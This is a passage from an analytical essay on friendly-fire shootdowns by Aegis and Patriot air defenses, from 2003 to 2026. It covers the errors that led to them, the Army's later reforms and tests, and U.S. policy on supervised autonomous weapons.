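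The second jet was about a minute behind and had recently taken fuel from the first. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile heading toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and told his weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the distance at 100 feet. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. U.S. Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that the ship had shot down.

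None of these accounts suggests that the ship's computer fired by itself. The investigators treated the shots as the captain's decisions.

### Why the jets looked like missiles

Most of Gettysburg's usual ways to recognize a returning jet were working badly. Sailors told investigators that the IFF equipment often failed. It sometimes showed old replies, did not display replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5, or could not match a reply to the radar picture the ships shared. Link 16, the data network on which aircraft report their position and identity, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening.

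The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the first shot so that its helicopter could land. A jet that had been approaching for some time could therefore have appeared on the screen suddenly, as a low-flying missile does when it comes over the horizon. A Navy radar plane overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar was faulty too.

The two jets showed up as "unknown". The crew took them for cruise missiles, partly because of what Air Force Times quotes the investigators as calling an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. How much a missing reply should count depends on how often friendly aircraft appear not to answer. If a missile never answers, then:

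weight of a missing reply = 1 ÷ share of friendly aircraft that appear silent

Suppose, for illustration, that working IFF equipment fails to show a reply from 5 percent of friendly aircraft. A missile, which never replies, is then 20 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to appear silent. If the equipment is also down half the time, 52.5 percent of friendly aircraft appear silent and the ratio falls to 1.9. A crew that didn't know about the fault would overestimate the ratio by a factor of about ten. This is why the condition of the IFF equipment was almost as important as what it displayed.

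The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could not have known that the aircraft's transponder had failed. On Gettysburg, the ship's own equipment was faulty, and some sailors knew it was unreliable. But a new watch had just taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that these operators did not know about the malfunction.

The change of watch also complicates the usual remedy for tired operators, which is to shorten their watches. Shorter watches require more handovers, and each handover is a chance to lose information. The investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" might have weakened the watch team's grasp of events, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online mentions crew fatigue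 as one possible factor. Boredom is an unlikely explanation because the shootdown followed several hours of missile and drone attacks.

The crew's most damaging belief may have been that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone certain of that will treat any remaining track as hostile, or at least not friendly, however weak the other evidence. A jet returning to a carrier also flies toward the ship an anti-ship missile would be aimed at, so its direction would have seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

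That belief began with the planning. Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and many of the sailors on watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The air wing had prepared a briefing on air defense, but the officer responsible for the group's air and missile defense had not fully approved it, and some units never received it. When the Houthis responded early, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors with concerns. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned.

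The ships had also had little practice working together. Gettysburg had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had returned only three or four days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships. One official in the group said they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try another way.

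### "Stop shooting at us"

The investigators found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". But they failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The public accounts don't list them, but speed may have been one, because a jet about to land on a carrier flies much slower than most cruise missiles.

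Hindsight may have influenced this finding, as Hawley thought it had influenced the Army's judgment of the tactical director in 2003. Evidence scattered among several ships may look sufficient once an investigator has gathered it. But the finding is easier to accept here than in either Patriot case, because people on the carrier were expecting the jets and talking to their crews. They could have corrected Gettysburg's mistake without interpreting a radar track.

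According to the investigators' timeline, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", apparently the marking for friendly aircraft, at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on a contact that the group had labeled a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." By then it was too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire, to save the first jet.

The battle watch captain, apparently the officer running the strike group staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them. Both accounts can be true if the callers lacked the authority to order one.

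Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so only an order given within seconds could have prevented the second launch. The rest of the five minutes mattered mainly for the third jet, and it's unclear why the ship never fired at it. If someone on board recognized the mistake and held fire, that was a successful human veto, but the jet may have landed or flown out of the ship's way first.

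Nobody seems to have aborted either missile in flight. The Washington Times writes that the second one "deactivated before impact", which could suggest that an operator destroyed it. This is unlikely, because the aircrew reported seeing the missile chase them, burn out, miss, and explode in the water.

The strike group's staff could veto a human captain's decision to fire, much as an operator can veto a Patriot launch in automatic mode. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, while their superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. Gettysburg could therefore fire unless someone above its captain intervened, and if confusion kept the staff from intervening, the shot would go ahead.

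This arrangement helps in a missile attack, when a ship that has to ask permission to fire may not survive. But requiring a person to make the decision doesn't determine whether others must consent or only have a chance to object. Many people in the strike group could object, but they needed to know that Gettysburg was about to fire, that the target was friendly, and that it was their job to interrupt.

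They may not have known the first of these. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the engagement told investigators that there was no warning before the shot, according to the same Business Insider article. Announcing each target over the radio a few seconds before firing would delay the shot against a real missile, and it would help only if the radio was clear and somebody was listening. But it would give people elsewhere who had the missing information a chance to recognize the target.

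The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult, because the admiral had about a minute to learn of the first launch, realize it was a mistake and get an order to the ship. There was more time before the first shot, but anyone outside Gettysburg had less reason to think they needed to intervene.

### The Navy's verdict

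The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it.

Central Command had used a more lenient standard for the Tornado, judging the Patriot crew by what it believed at the time. Judging Hodges by the information available to him makes him partly responsible for not knowing it. This is reasonable for a captain, who can ask about faulty equipment and demand more training before a battle, whereas the lieutenant in the Patriot van didn't have that control over her unit. The investigators therefore held that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew.

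The Navy replaced him in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and notes that the released report does not state whether the Navy fired him for cause. A senior official told reporters that the service had taken "accountability actions", but said he felt no obligation to publish them. The Navy's accompanying summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only the lack of joint training, backup and cohesion as contributing causes and does not mention the equipment.

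Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told. This criticism is more useful than telling the last person in the sequence to be careful. Each fault might have been tolerable by itself, but someone needed to assess their combined risk before the ship went into combat.

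A Navy official told TWZ that the software fault affecting how Gettysburg's IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy said it had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. At the time of the briefing, the official said the fleet was still "on a path" to clearing its backlog of software problems.

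More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. If many of them had the same fault, it cannot fully explain Gettysburg's shootdown, since no other ship had as serious a friendly-fire incident during the campaign. Other crews may have recognized the problem and compensated for it, or they may never have faced a faulty IFF display, an incoming attack and a returning jet at once. These explanations have very different implications for how well people can make up for bad information, but the public record does not show which is right.

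Luck also kept at least one other mistake from doing damage. In February 2024 the crew of a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to the Business Insider article.

### Four American jets in 2026

Three U.S. Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on March 1, 2026, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Darkness was not a factor, though a pilot or missile crew firing from a distance may not have been able to see the aircraft even in daylight.

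The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. That term can include fighters as well as ground-based missiles, and later reports attributed the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If those reports are correct, the case is not evidence about Patriot. CENTCOM's statement does not support claims that AI chose the targets, since it said only that the cause was under investigation.

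If one pilot shot down all three aircraft, the losses may be one mistake repeated three times, since a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile has little reason to identify each aircraft separately. Counting three failures of human judgment would then exaggerate how often people make such mistakes, though it would correctly describe the harm.

Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on December 4, 2026. The pilot ejected and rescuers recovered him. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) reported that American officials first suspected an Iranian surface-to-air missile. Iran denied this and said another F-16 had fired the missile. Two days after the loss, Central Command attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

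That assessment was preliminary, and the investigation was continuing. DeCamp (2026), in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, relays a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory also involved a second F-16. Central Command confirmed only that the other aircraft was American. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, points out that it is also unclear whether anything hit the jet. A pilot can lose an aircraft while reacting to a missile that would have missed, and the second crew that Gettysburg fired at nearly did.

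A fighter pilot probably chose the target in the F-16 case, and also in Kuwait if the later reports are right. The pilots may still have relied heavily on a computer's display, a controller's instructions or an IFF system. Until investigators publish what the pilots saw and heard, nobody can tell whether they misread accurate information or acted sensibly on information that was wrong.

If officials had kept to their first theory about the F-16, its loss would have counted as an Iranian success. The Pentagon has since said it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Anyone counting such incidents will have to search for both terms, and the new one doesn't indicate that the target was on the shooter's own side.

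### Whether people do better than automatic fire

Sorting these cases into human and automated errors is harder than it sounds, because both kinds of decision depend on computers and people.

| Case | Source of the wrong identification | How the shot came about |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The computer labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile | The crew probably approved it |
| White's F/A-18, 2003 | The computer reported a ballistic missile, probably a false track | The system fired once a person had readied a launcher |
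| Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew took "unknown" tracks for cruise missiles | The captain decided to fire |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | A Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired |
| F-16, 2026 | Not public | Another American aircraft targeted it |

The Gettysburg incident is the best test of the idea that a human decision prevents these errors, because people both misidentified the jets and decided to shoot. It shows that a human decision does not always prevent them. The captain outranked anyone in a Patriot van and had a larger team, and many other people could have intervened, but the ship still fired twice.

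It does not disprove the weaker and more plausible idea that people prevent some errors. To test that, investigators would need to know:

share of mistakes prevented = mistakes stopped ÷ (mistakes stopped + mistakes carried out)

The public learns about mistakes that destroy an aircraft, but usually not about those that someone stops, so news of the shootdown doesn't show what share of mistakes were stopped. Among Gettysburg's three targets, the share is zero if the third jet escaped by chance and one-third if the crew deliberately held fire. If crews elsewhere in the fleet had quietly stopped 50 similar shots, the share would be 50 of 52, or 96 percent, even without counting the third jet.

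The share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft, which was 18 percent for Patriot in 2003, is also inconclusive. The strike group shot down four Houthi weapons around the time that Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, so the share would be two of six, or 33 percent. But people are studying that night because something went wrong, and the count leaves out any shots that missed their targets. Even before allowing for these problems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 78 percent.

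A longer period gives a much lower figure. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. If the Navy had correctly engaged one target in each of 200 attacks, Gettysburg's two mistakes would make up about 1 percent of all engagements. The actual number of engagements may differ, because one attack can involve many weapons and some attacks may have needed no response. A low share would also be partly due to the Navy facing far more real targets than Patriot did in 2003.

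A fair comparison would test human crews and automatic rules on the same tracks, with the same faults in IFF and Link 16, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot and the missiles they let through. An automatic rule that fired only at tracks moving at the speed of a cruise missile might have spared the jets Gettysburg fired on. But it would have missed the slow attack drones that the Houthis were also launching, and a rule broad enough to include the drones might have included the jets.

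## What was changed after 2003 and what was not

Since 2003 the U.S. Army has run at least four large tests with Patriot crews, each to evaluate a new version of the system's software. The results are the best public evidence of whether the lessons of the shootdowns changed what crews can do. Many come from the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), which publishes brief summaries and keeps much of the detail classified.

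The military did little about some lessons and tried to act on others without much success. In a few cases the outcome is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the remedy worked.

| Lesson | Response | Later public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give operators more control | More oversight of firing decisions | Tried, but mistakes like those of 2003 recurred in tests |
| Train on false alarms and surprises | Additions to existing courses | Tried, but testers still found the training inadequate in 2017 |
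| Keep experienced crews in post | Little change | Mostly ignored as of 2017 |
| Make IFF reliable | Upgrade from Mode 4 to Mode 5 | Patriot's results are not public |
| Share one picture of the air | Satellite radio, later a new command network | Better by 2007, but results for the new network are classified |
| Create safe return corridors | Not public | Not public |
| Check British IFF in flight and warn aircrew of failures | Changes under way in May 2004 | Not public |

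### Taking away the authority to fire

The quickest remedy came during the war, when the Air Force responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing Patriot's engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot, even for self-defense. According to Hawley, a battery could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved it. This ended the self-defense exception under which a crew had fired on the Tornado, believing it was an anti-radiation missile.

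The new rule also meant that a launch would go ahead only if someone approved it in time, whereas in automatic mode it goes ahead unless someone objects in time. A late decision could therefore spare a friendly aircraft that no one had recognized, but it could also let a real missile through.

Ballistic missiles leave the least time for an answer. In the time budget worked out earlier, a crew that made no radio calls had 30 seconds to decide about such a missile, and each question and answer took 15 seconds. If the battery has to ask its battalion and the battalion has to ask the Air Force, no time is left. Some targets allow more time. The Army's history of the campaign put the time to detect and engage one of Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles at roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. That might be enough for a quick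 approval, but hardly for a discussion.

Two formulas describe the trade-off:

missiles let through = real missiles × (1 − share of requests answered in time × share approved)

aircraft shot down = mistaken requests × share answered in time × share wrongly approved

Suppose the Air Force answers 80 percent of requests in time. Among those requests, it approves 95 percent of shots at real missiles and 10 percent of shots at friendly aircraft. With the nine missiles and two aircraft of 2003, this would save about 1.8 aircraft and let about 2.2 missiles through. The imperfect operator in the earlier example saved one aircraft and let 0.45 missiles through. At 1.5 deaths per aircraft and one per missile, the rule would save slightly more lives than it lost, but at ten deaths per missile it would cause a net loss of about 19 lives. Late answers account for 1.8 of the 2.2 missiles, so on these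 assumptions a faster link would help more than better judgment at headquarters.

The person approving the shot may also know things the crew does not. Air traffic control had cleared the Tornado to land, so an Air Force officer who could reach the right controller would have had a good chance of saving it. The advantage would have been smaller for White's F/A-18 if the missile track was false, because an officer at a distant headquarters would have received the same report from the same radars and might have approved the shot.

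Hawley thought the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Its effect on missile defense was never tested, because Patriot units launched no more missiles in that war and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The lack of further friendly-fire shootdowns is also weak evidence that the rule worked, since nearly half of the 30 days in the Defense Science Board's count had already passed. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot.

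### What "more operator control" meant

Moving the authority elsewhere did not change how the crew and the computer shared the work. The Defense Science Board recommended changing that too, in a study that ran from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but Hawley quotes two unclassified extracts, in which the Board asked for Patriot to move toward "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

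In its public summary, the Board recommended a protocol with "more operator oversight and control of major system actions". A system that fires unless the operator interrupts it could also meet this looser demand. The Board may have chosen the looser wording because it expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at once.

Hawley's team had made similar recommendations to General Vane a month before the Board's report. The team wanted soldiers to make the final firing decisions, and it did not count "uncritical acquiescence" to the computer's recommendations as effective control. By that standard, switching every battery to semi-automatic mode would not have been enough, because the crews would also have needed the knowledge to refuse a recommendation.

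### The PDB-6 test

The Army's main technical response was a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), meant to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. The Army tested it with soldiers from the summer of 2006 to early 2007, and Hawley's team evaluated how the soldiers worked with it.

The Army also used the test to try making firing decisions in a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, which would work much like the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the center succeeded, it would take over the role of "trigger-puller" from the usual combination of battery and battalion vans. Hawley considered this an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone.

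It first had to be shown that the center gave people a better understanding of the air battle, and that they could use it fast enough. Moving a decision from the battery to the battalion can add an exchange of messages when there are few seconds to spare. More people also don't guarantee better information, as the Vincennes shootdown had shown.

While preparing for the test from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, the unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the performance goals. Hawley's team found that the unit spent too little effort on fighting the air battle, its main task in the test. The standards were too low, and soldiers received poor feedback on their performance.

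During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Those conditions included lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched to the wrong object. In December 2004 the U.S. Army had announced software to correlate objects better, so at least one fault it had set out to fix was still occurring two years later.

Hawley doesn't give a count, so nobody can compare the result with the 18 percent figure from 2003. A comparison would be difficult anyway, because a test with many hard cases should produce more mistakes than a war where most engagements are simple.

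DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007) was more positive about the equipment. Patriot hit its target in all three flight tests of the new PDB-6 software, and it worked markedly better with other air defense systems than it had in 2002. But the software increased the workload of some operators, and some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

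The Army also had only one simulator that fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment, so it could test only one battery at a time this way. This was a serious gap, because the F/A-18 shootdown involved reports from several batteries, and the new center was meant to coordinate batteries. DOT&E's recommendation from a year earlier that the Army's simulators model IFF was also still open, so the simulated battles were probably a poor test of whether a crew would hold fire on an aircraft with a failed transponder.

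Hawley argues that poorly prepared soldiers can make a test "hollow", a term he takes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. When such soldiers make mistakes, nobody can tell whether the cause was the new software, their lack of practice or both. Planners often respond by scripting events that the soldiers can handle, which removes the surprises that the Board had asked for. Hawley saw a great deal of scripting during the PDB-6 test.

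The mistakes in the test were still reasonable evidence of how Patriot would perform in practice, because the Army was going to give PDB-6 to crews with ordinary training. But they couldn't show what better crews might achieve.

Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, with a promise to fix the problems later. The request for release mostly left out the difficulties crews had in the test.

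He also explains why such promises are easier to enforce for equipment than for training. When testers find a fault in the hardware or software, the program manager must submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. Other Army commands were responsible for training, and the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. A fault in training could therefore go uncorrected for years, even if no one had decided to leave it that way.

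In 2007 Hawley still listed the Fire Coordination Center among the forthcoming improvements. It's unclear whether the center ever took over the firing decision.

### Ten years of the same finding about crews

DOT&E repeated its criticism of Patriot's training after every major test for the next decade. According to its report for 2017, the training did not prepare operators for complex engagements in the PDB-8 test, which ended that November, or in the earlier PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 tests. In December 2004, the Army had publicly described the same training as extensive and "highly realistic".

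The Army also had few experienced operators to spare. DOT&E reported that before the PDB-7 test, which began in May 2012, the Army transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. That may have been the right choice for the deploying units, but it left the test unit with many beginners. In its history of the 2003 campaign, the Army had suggested putting more senior officers in charge of batteries because crews had to decide so quickly. That would have improved the judgment at the top of a battery, but a senior officer can't make up for operators who leave the console just as they are becoming good at the job.

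Patriot hit all five of its targets in the PDB-8 test. But DOT&E asked the Army to stop announcing target launches in future flight tests and to spread them over longer periods, which suggests that crews had known roughly when to expect a target. Crews who know this get little practice in deciding that a target is not real.

Two other recommendations were even more directly connected to the shootdowns. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2005), DOT&E asked the Army to test Patriot during exercises with other services and allies, with large numbers of different aircraft in the air, and it was still asking twelve years later. Without such exercises, the Army had limited evidence of how often crews would mistake a friend for an enemy when almost everything in the air was friendly, as in 2003.

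The other recommendation was to fire Patriot at a target that imitated an anti-radiation missile. The Army had scheduled such a test for December 2007, but DOT&E still listed the recommendation as open in 2013 and 2017. The test was mainly meant to check computer models and would not have shown whether crews could identify a Tornado. It might still have helped, because better data on how a real anti-radiation missile appears on Patriot's radar would make it easier to narrow the criteria that the Tornado had met.

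Hawley judged in 2017 that the most important improvement was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army had added oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors encouraged trainees to question the computer's classification and identification, and taught them how to check them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had received little such training.

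Other things had hardly changed. Training was not much longer, and most of the new material had simply been added to old courses. The Army had not adopted new training methods that experts had recommended. Its routine assignments still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had never seen.

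Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. This goes a little too far, since an untrained operator might still refuse a shot out of caution, though such refusals would stop correct shots as well as mistaken ones.

He had criticized Patriot's training for many years, so his verdict needs support from someone else, and DOT&E's findings provide much of it. They are not entirely separate from his, because his team evaluated the soldiers' performance in the PDB-6 test, but DOT&E reached the same conclusion after three later tests. In its report for 2018, DOT&E judged PDB-8 as good as PDB-7 or better overall. It also reported that the long-standing training problems continued and that there were new problems in how people and the system worked together. The details are classified.

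### A better answer from the aircraft

One remedy is to train crews to doubt a missing IFF reply, and another is to make sure friendly aircraft reply. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the weakness of Mode 4 "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

The military has since moved toward Mode 5, and PDB-8 improved Patriot's ability to use it. The public test reports don't give the share of friendly aircraft that Patriot fails to recognize with the new equipment. Mode 5 can still fail to identify friendly aircraft, as Gettysburg's faulty equipment showed in 2024.

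A more reliable IFF also gives a crew better grounds for treating each silent aircraft as an enemy. If an upgrade reduces the share of friendly aircraft that appear silent from 5 percent to 1 percent, a fifth as many are at risk, which is a large benefit. But by the formula used for Gettysburg, the weight of a missing reply rises from 20 to 100, so the few friendly aircraft whose equipment still fails depend more on other protection.

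According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the RAF's Board of Inquiry made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command then added two measures. Every aircraft would complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff, and engineers would modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure set off a cockpit warning.

A check after takeoff would catch a fault that appeared after the ground crew's test. A cockpit warning would also catch a failure on the way home, when the check might not be repeated. The aircrew could then follow the procedure for returning without IFF, if the misleading instructions had also been corrected.

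These changes would have given the Tornado's crew a good chance of avoiding the shootdown, even without any improvement in Patriot. But they could not help against a false track, which has no transponder. They also left Patriot's missile criteria and rules of engagement to the Americans. The Board could only ask that the U.S. investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers at U.S. Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

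In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence wrote that the recommendations were "currently being implemented", but the published summary predates any results.

Safe return corridors could protect aircraft that IFF fails to identify, because they don't depend on the aircraft's equipment. The Defense Science Board recommended them, and the RAF inquiry asked planners and operations staff to coordinate airspace more closely. Neither explained how a corridor should affect a track that the computer has labeled a missile. If the label overrides the corridor, the corridor won't protect an aircraft that the computer mistakes for a missile. It's unclear what the Army and Air Force did about corridors afterward.

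### From a lone battery to a shared picture

By December 2004, the Army had added satellite radio to the battalion command post, giving it voice and data links to the higher headquarters responsible for identification and permission to fire. Such links could reduce the drawbacks of having the Air Force control each shot. They would not by themselves have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because that crew's weak connection was between the battery and its own battalion.

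The longer-term plan was to replace Patriot with the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which the United States was developing with European partners. Each MEADS battery would have three radars that could scan in every direction and close connections to other air defense systems. The Defense Science Board thought this should give crews a much better understanding of the airspace. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the program expected to give extensive attention to preventing friendly fire.

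The Board expected Patriot to have fully evolved into MEADS by about 2015, but it advised the Pentagon to keep Patriot in good condition until the new parts had been shown to work. But by late 2011, DOT&E was reporting that the Pentagon had decided not to field MEADS, and the United States stopped helping to develop it in 2013. Patriot crews therefore had to wait for another way to connect their batteries.

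The Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) is its successor in this respect. It connects Patriot radars and launchers with Sentinel radars, a different type, in one network that soldiers control from engagement operations centers. A crew can thus use data from radars other than its own, so it may still be able to check a doubtful track if one connection fails or one radar is poorly placed.

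This could help expose the kind of ghost missile Postol described, because it should not appear in the same place on every radar. But the software has to detect that the radars' reports differ. If it merges them into one track, the network may make a false missile look better confirmed, as may have happened near Karbala.

The Army ran the first full operational test of IBCS between August 2021 and October 2022, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. DOT&E examined whether soldiers could operate the system and whether their training was adequate, two areas in which Patriot had repeatedly done poorly, but its findings on both are classified. The Pentagon approved full production in April 2023. A year later, DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections it had recommended.

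Problems with the simulations of enemy attacks delayed a follow-on test until June 2025. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Army expected to finish it by the end of March 2026, and the assessment would again be classified. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, reports that an Army air defense battalion conducted a successful flight test on October 2, 2025. This shows that soldiers can use the network to fight a real target, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice a false target.

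The replacement for Patriot's radar is not as far along. It will cover all directions at once, as the MEADS radars would have. After a test of three prototypes in 2024, DOT&E concluded in *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* that the radar was "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and take down. The Army has moved its decision on full production to the end of fiscal year 2028, about 13 years after the Board had expected MEADS to take over.

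DOT&E's capacity is also shrinking. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says that in May 2025 the secretary of defense ordered the office to cut civilian staff and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office still reports on IBCS and the new radar. But most of the public evidence that Patriot's training problems persisted after 2007 came from DOT&E, so fewer staff could make similar problems harder to detect in the next system.

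DOT&E also wrote in its 2025 report that surveys are often the only way to measure soldiers' workload, fatigue and frustration. That may be true of frustration, but Hawley warned in 2007 against relying on questionnaires alone to judge how operators affect a system's performance. Soldiers new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". For example, an operator who has never seen a false track can truthfully report that the display is easy to use.

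### Patriot in the 2026 war with Iran

In the war with Iran, Patriot crews have faced the kind of fight the Board predicted. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes Iranian strikes that combined attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while the United States was running short of interceptors.

Such mixed attacks make the operator's job harder. Automatic fire suits the ballistic missiles, but the drones fly more like aircraft and need more careful identification. The shortage also makes a mistaken launch more serious. In 2003, an interceptor that hit nothing mainly wasted money, but in 2026 it could mean one fewer for the next real missile. Crews therefore have another reason to hold fire when a track is doubtful, though holding fire is still as dangerous if the target is real.

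Defence Security Asia's *Iran's F-5 Breaches U.S. Patriot Shield* (2026), relaying NBC, reports that an aging Iranian F-5 fighter got through air defenses and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait. No public evidence shows that this happened because the engagement rules had made crews more reluctant to fire at aircraft. Radar may not have detected the jet in time, or the crew may have mistaken it for a friendly aircraft, since the F-5 is an American design.

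Friendly fire has continued. Abraham, in *Iran war*, counts four U.S. fighter jets lost to it, apparently the three F-15Es over Kuwait and the F-16 near Oman. So far there is no public evidence that a Patriot battery shot down any of them.

Even if that holds, it would be weak evidence that the reforms worked. In 2003 Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, then:

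chance of no shootdown = e^(−flights ÷ 20,500)

At the 2003 rate, another 41,000 flights would have had a 14 percent chance of passing without a shootdown. For about 61,000 flights, the chance would be 5 percent. Both figures assume that the flights were near about as many Patriot batteries as in 2003, and that the batteries were about as ready to fire. A count of the shots that crews refused to take would be more informative, but armies rarely publish one.

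An explosion in Bahrain in March 2026 is even harder to interpret. Researchers linked it to a Patriot interceptor, while officials dispute that a missile misfired. Even if the researchers are right, the interceptor could have malfunctioned after a justified launch or exploded while working as intended. Neither would mean that the crew should have refused the shot. No public evidence establishes what the crew was firing at, what its screens displayed, or whether anyone had a reason and enough time to stop the launch or abort the missile. Investigators would have to establish all of this to show that the human veto failed.

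## What weapons policy took from these cases

When governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, armies and navies had been using such weapons for about three decades. Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx could fire without an order for each shot. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that used them or similar weapons to defend ships, vehicles or bases.

Automated air defense systems became the accepted precedent for weapons that fire under human supervision, partly because a ban would have taken away equipment that many countries relied on. They were also easy to justify because they fired mostly at missiles and shells, they protected people, and some attacks came too fast for anyone to approve every shot. The shootdowns of 2003 did not change this, and in 2012 the United States wrote the precedent into policy.

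### The exemption for supervised defense

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets American policy. It was first issued in 2012, and the latest public text is from 2023. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

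Under these definitions, a Patriot battery is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode, so its category changes when the crew changes a setting. This is also true of some newer weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, though its operators still make the final decision to strike.

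An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more targets than the defenders could handle one by one. The weapon must be defending a base, ship, vehicle or aircraft that has people on it. It may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

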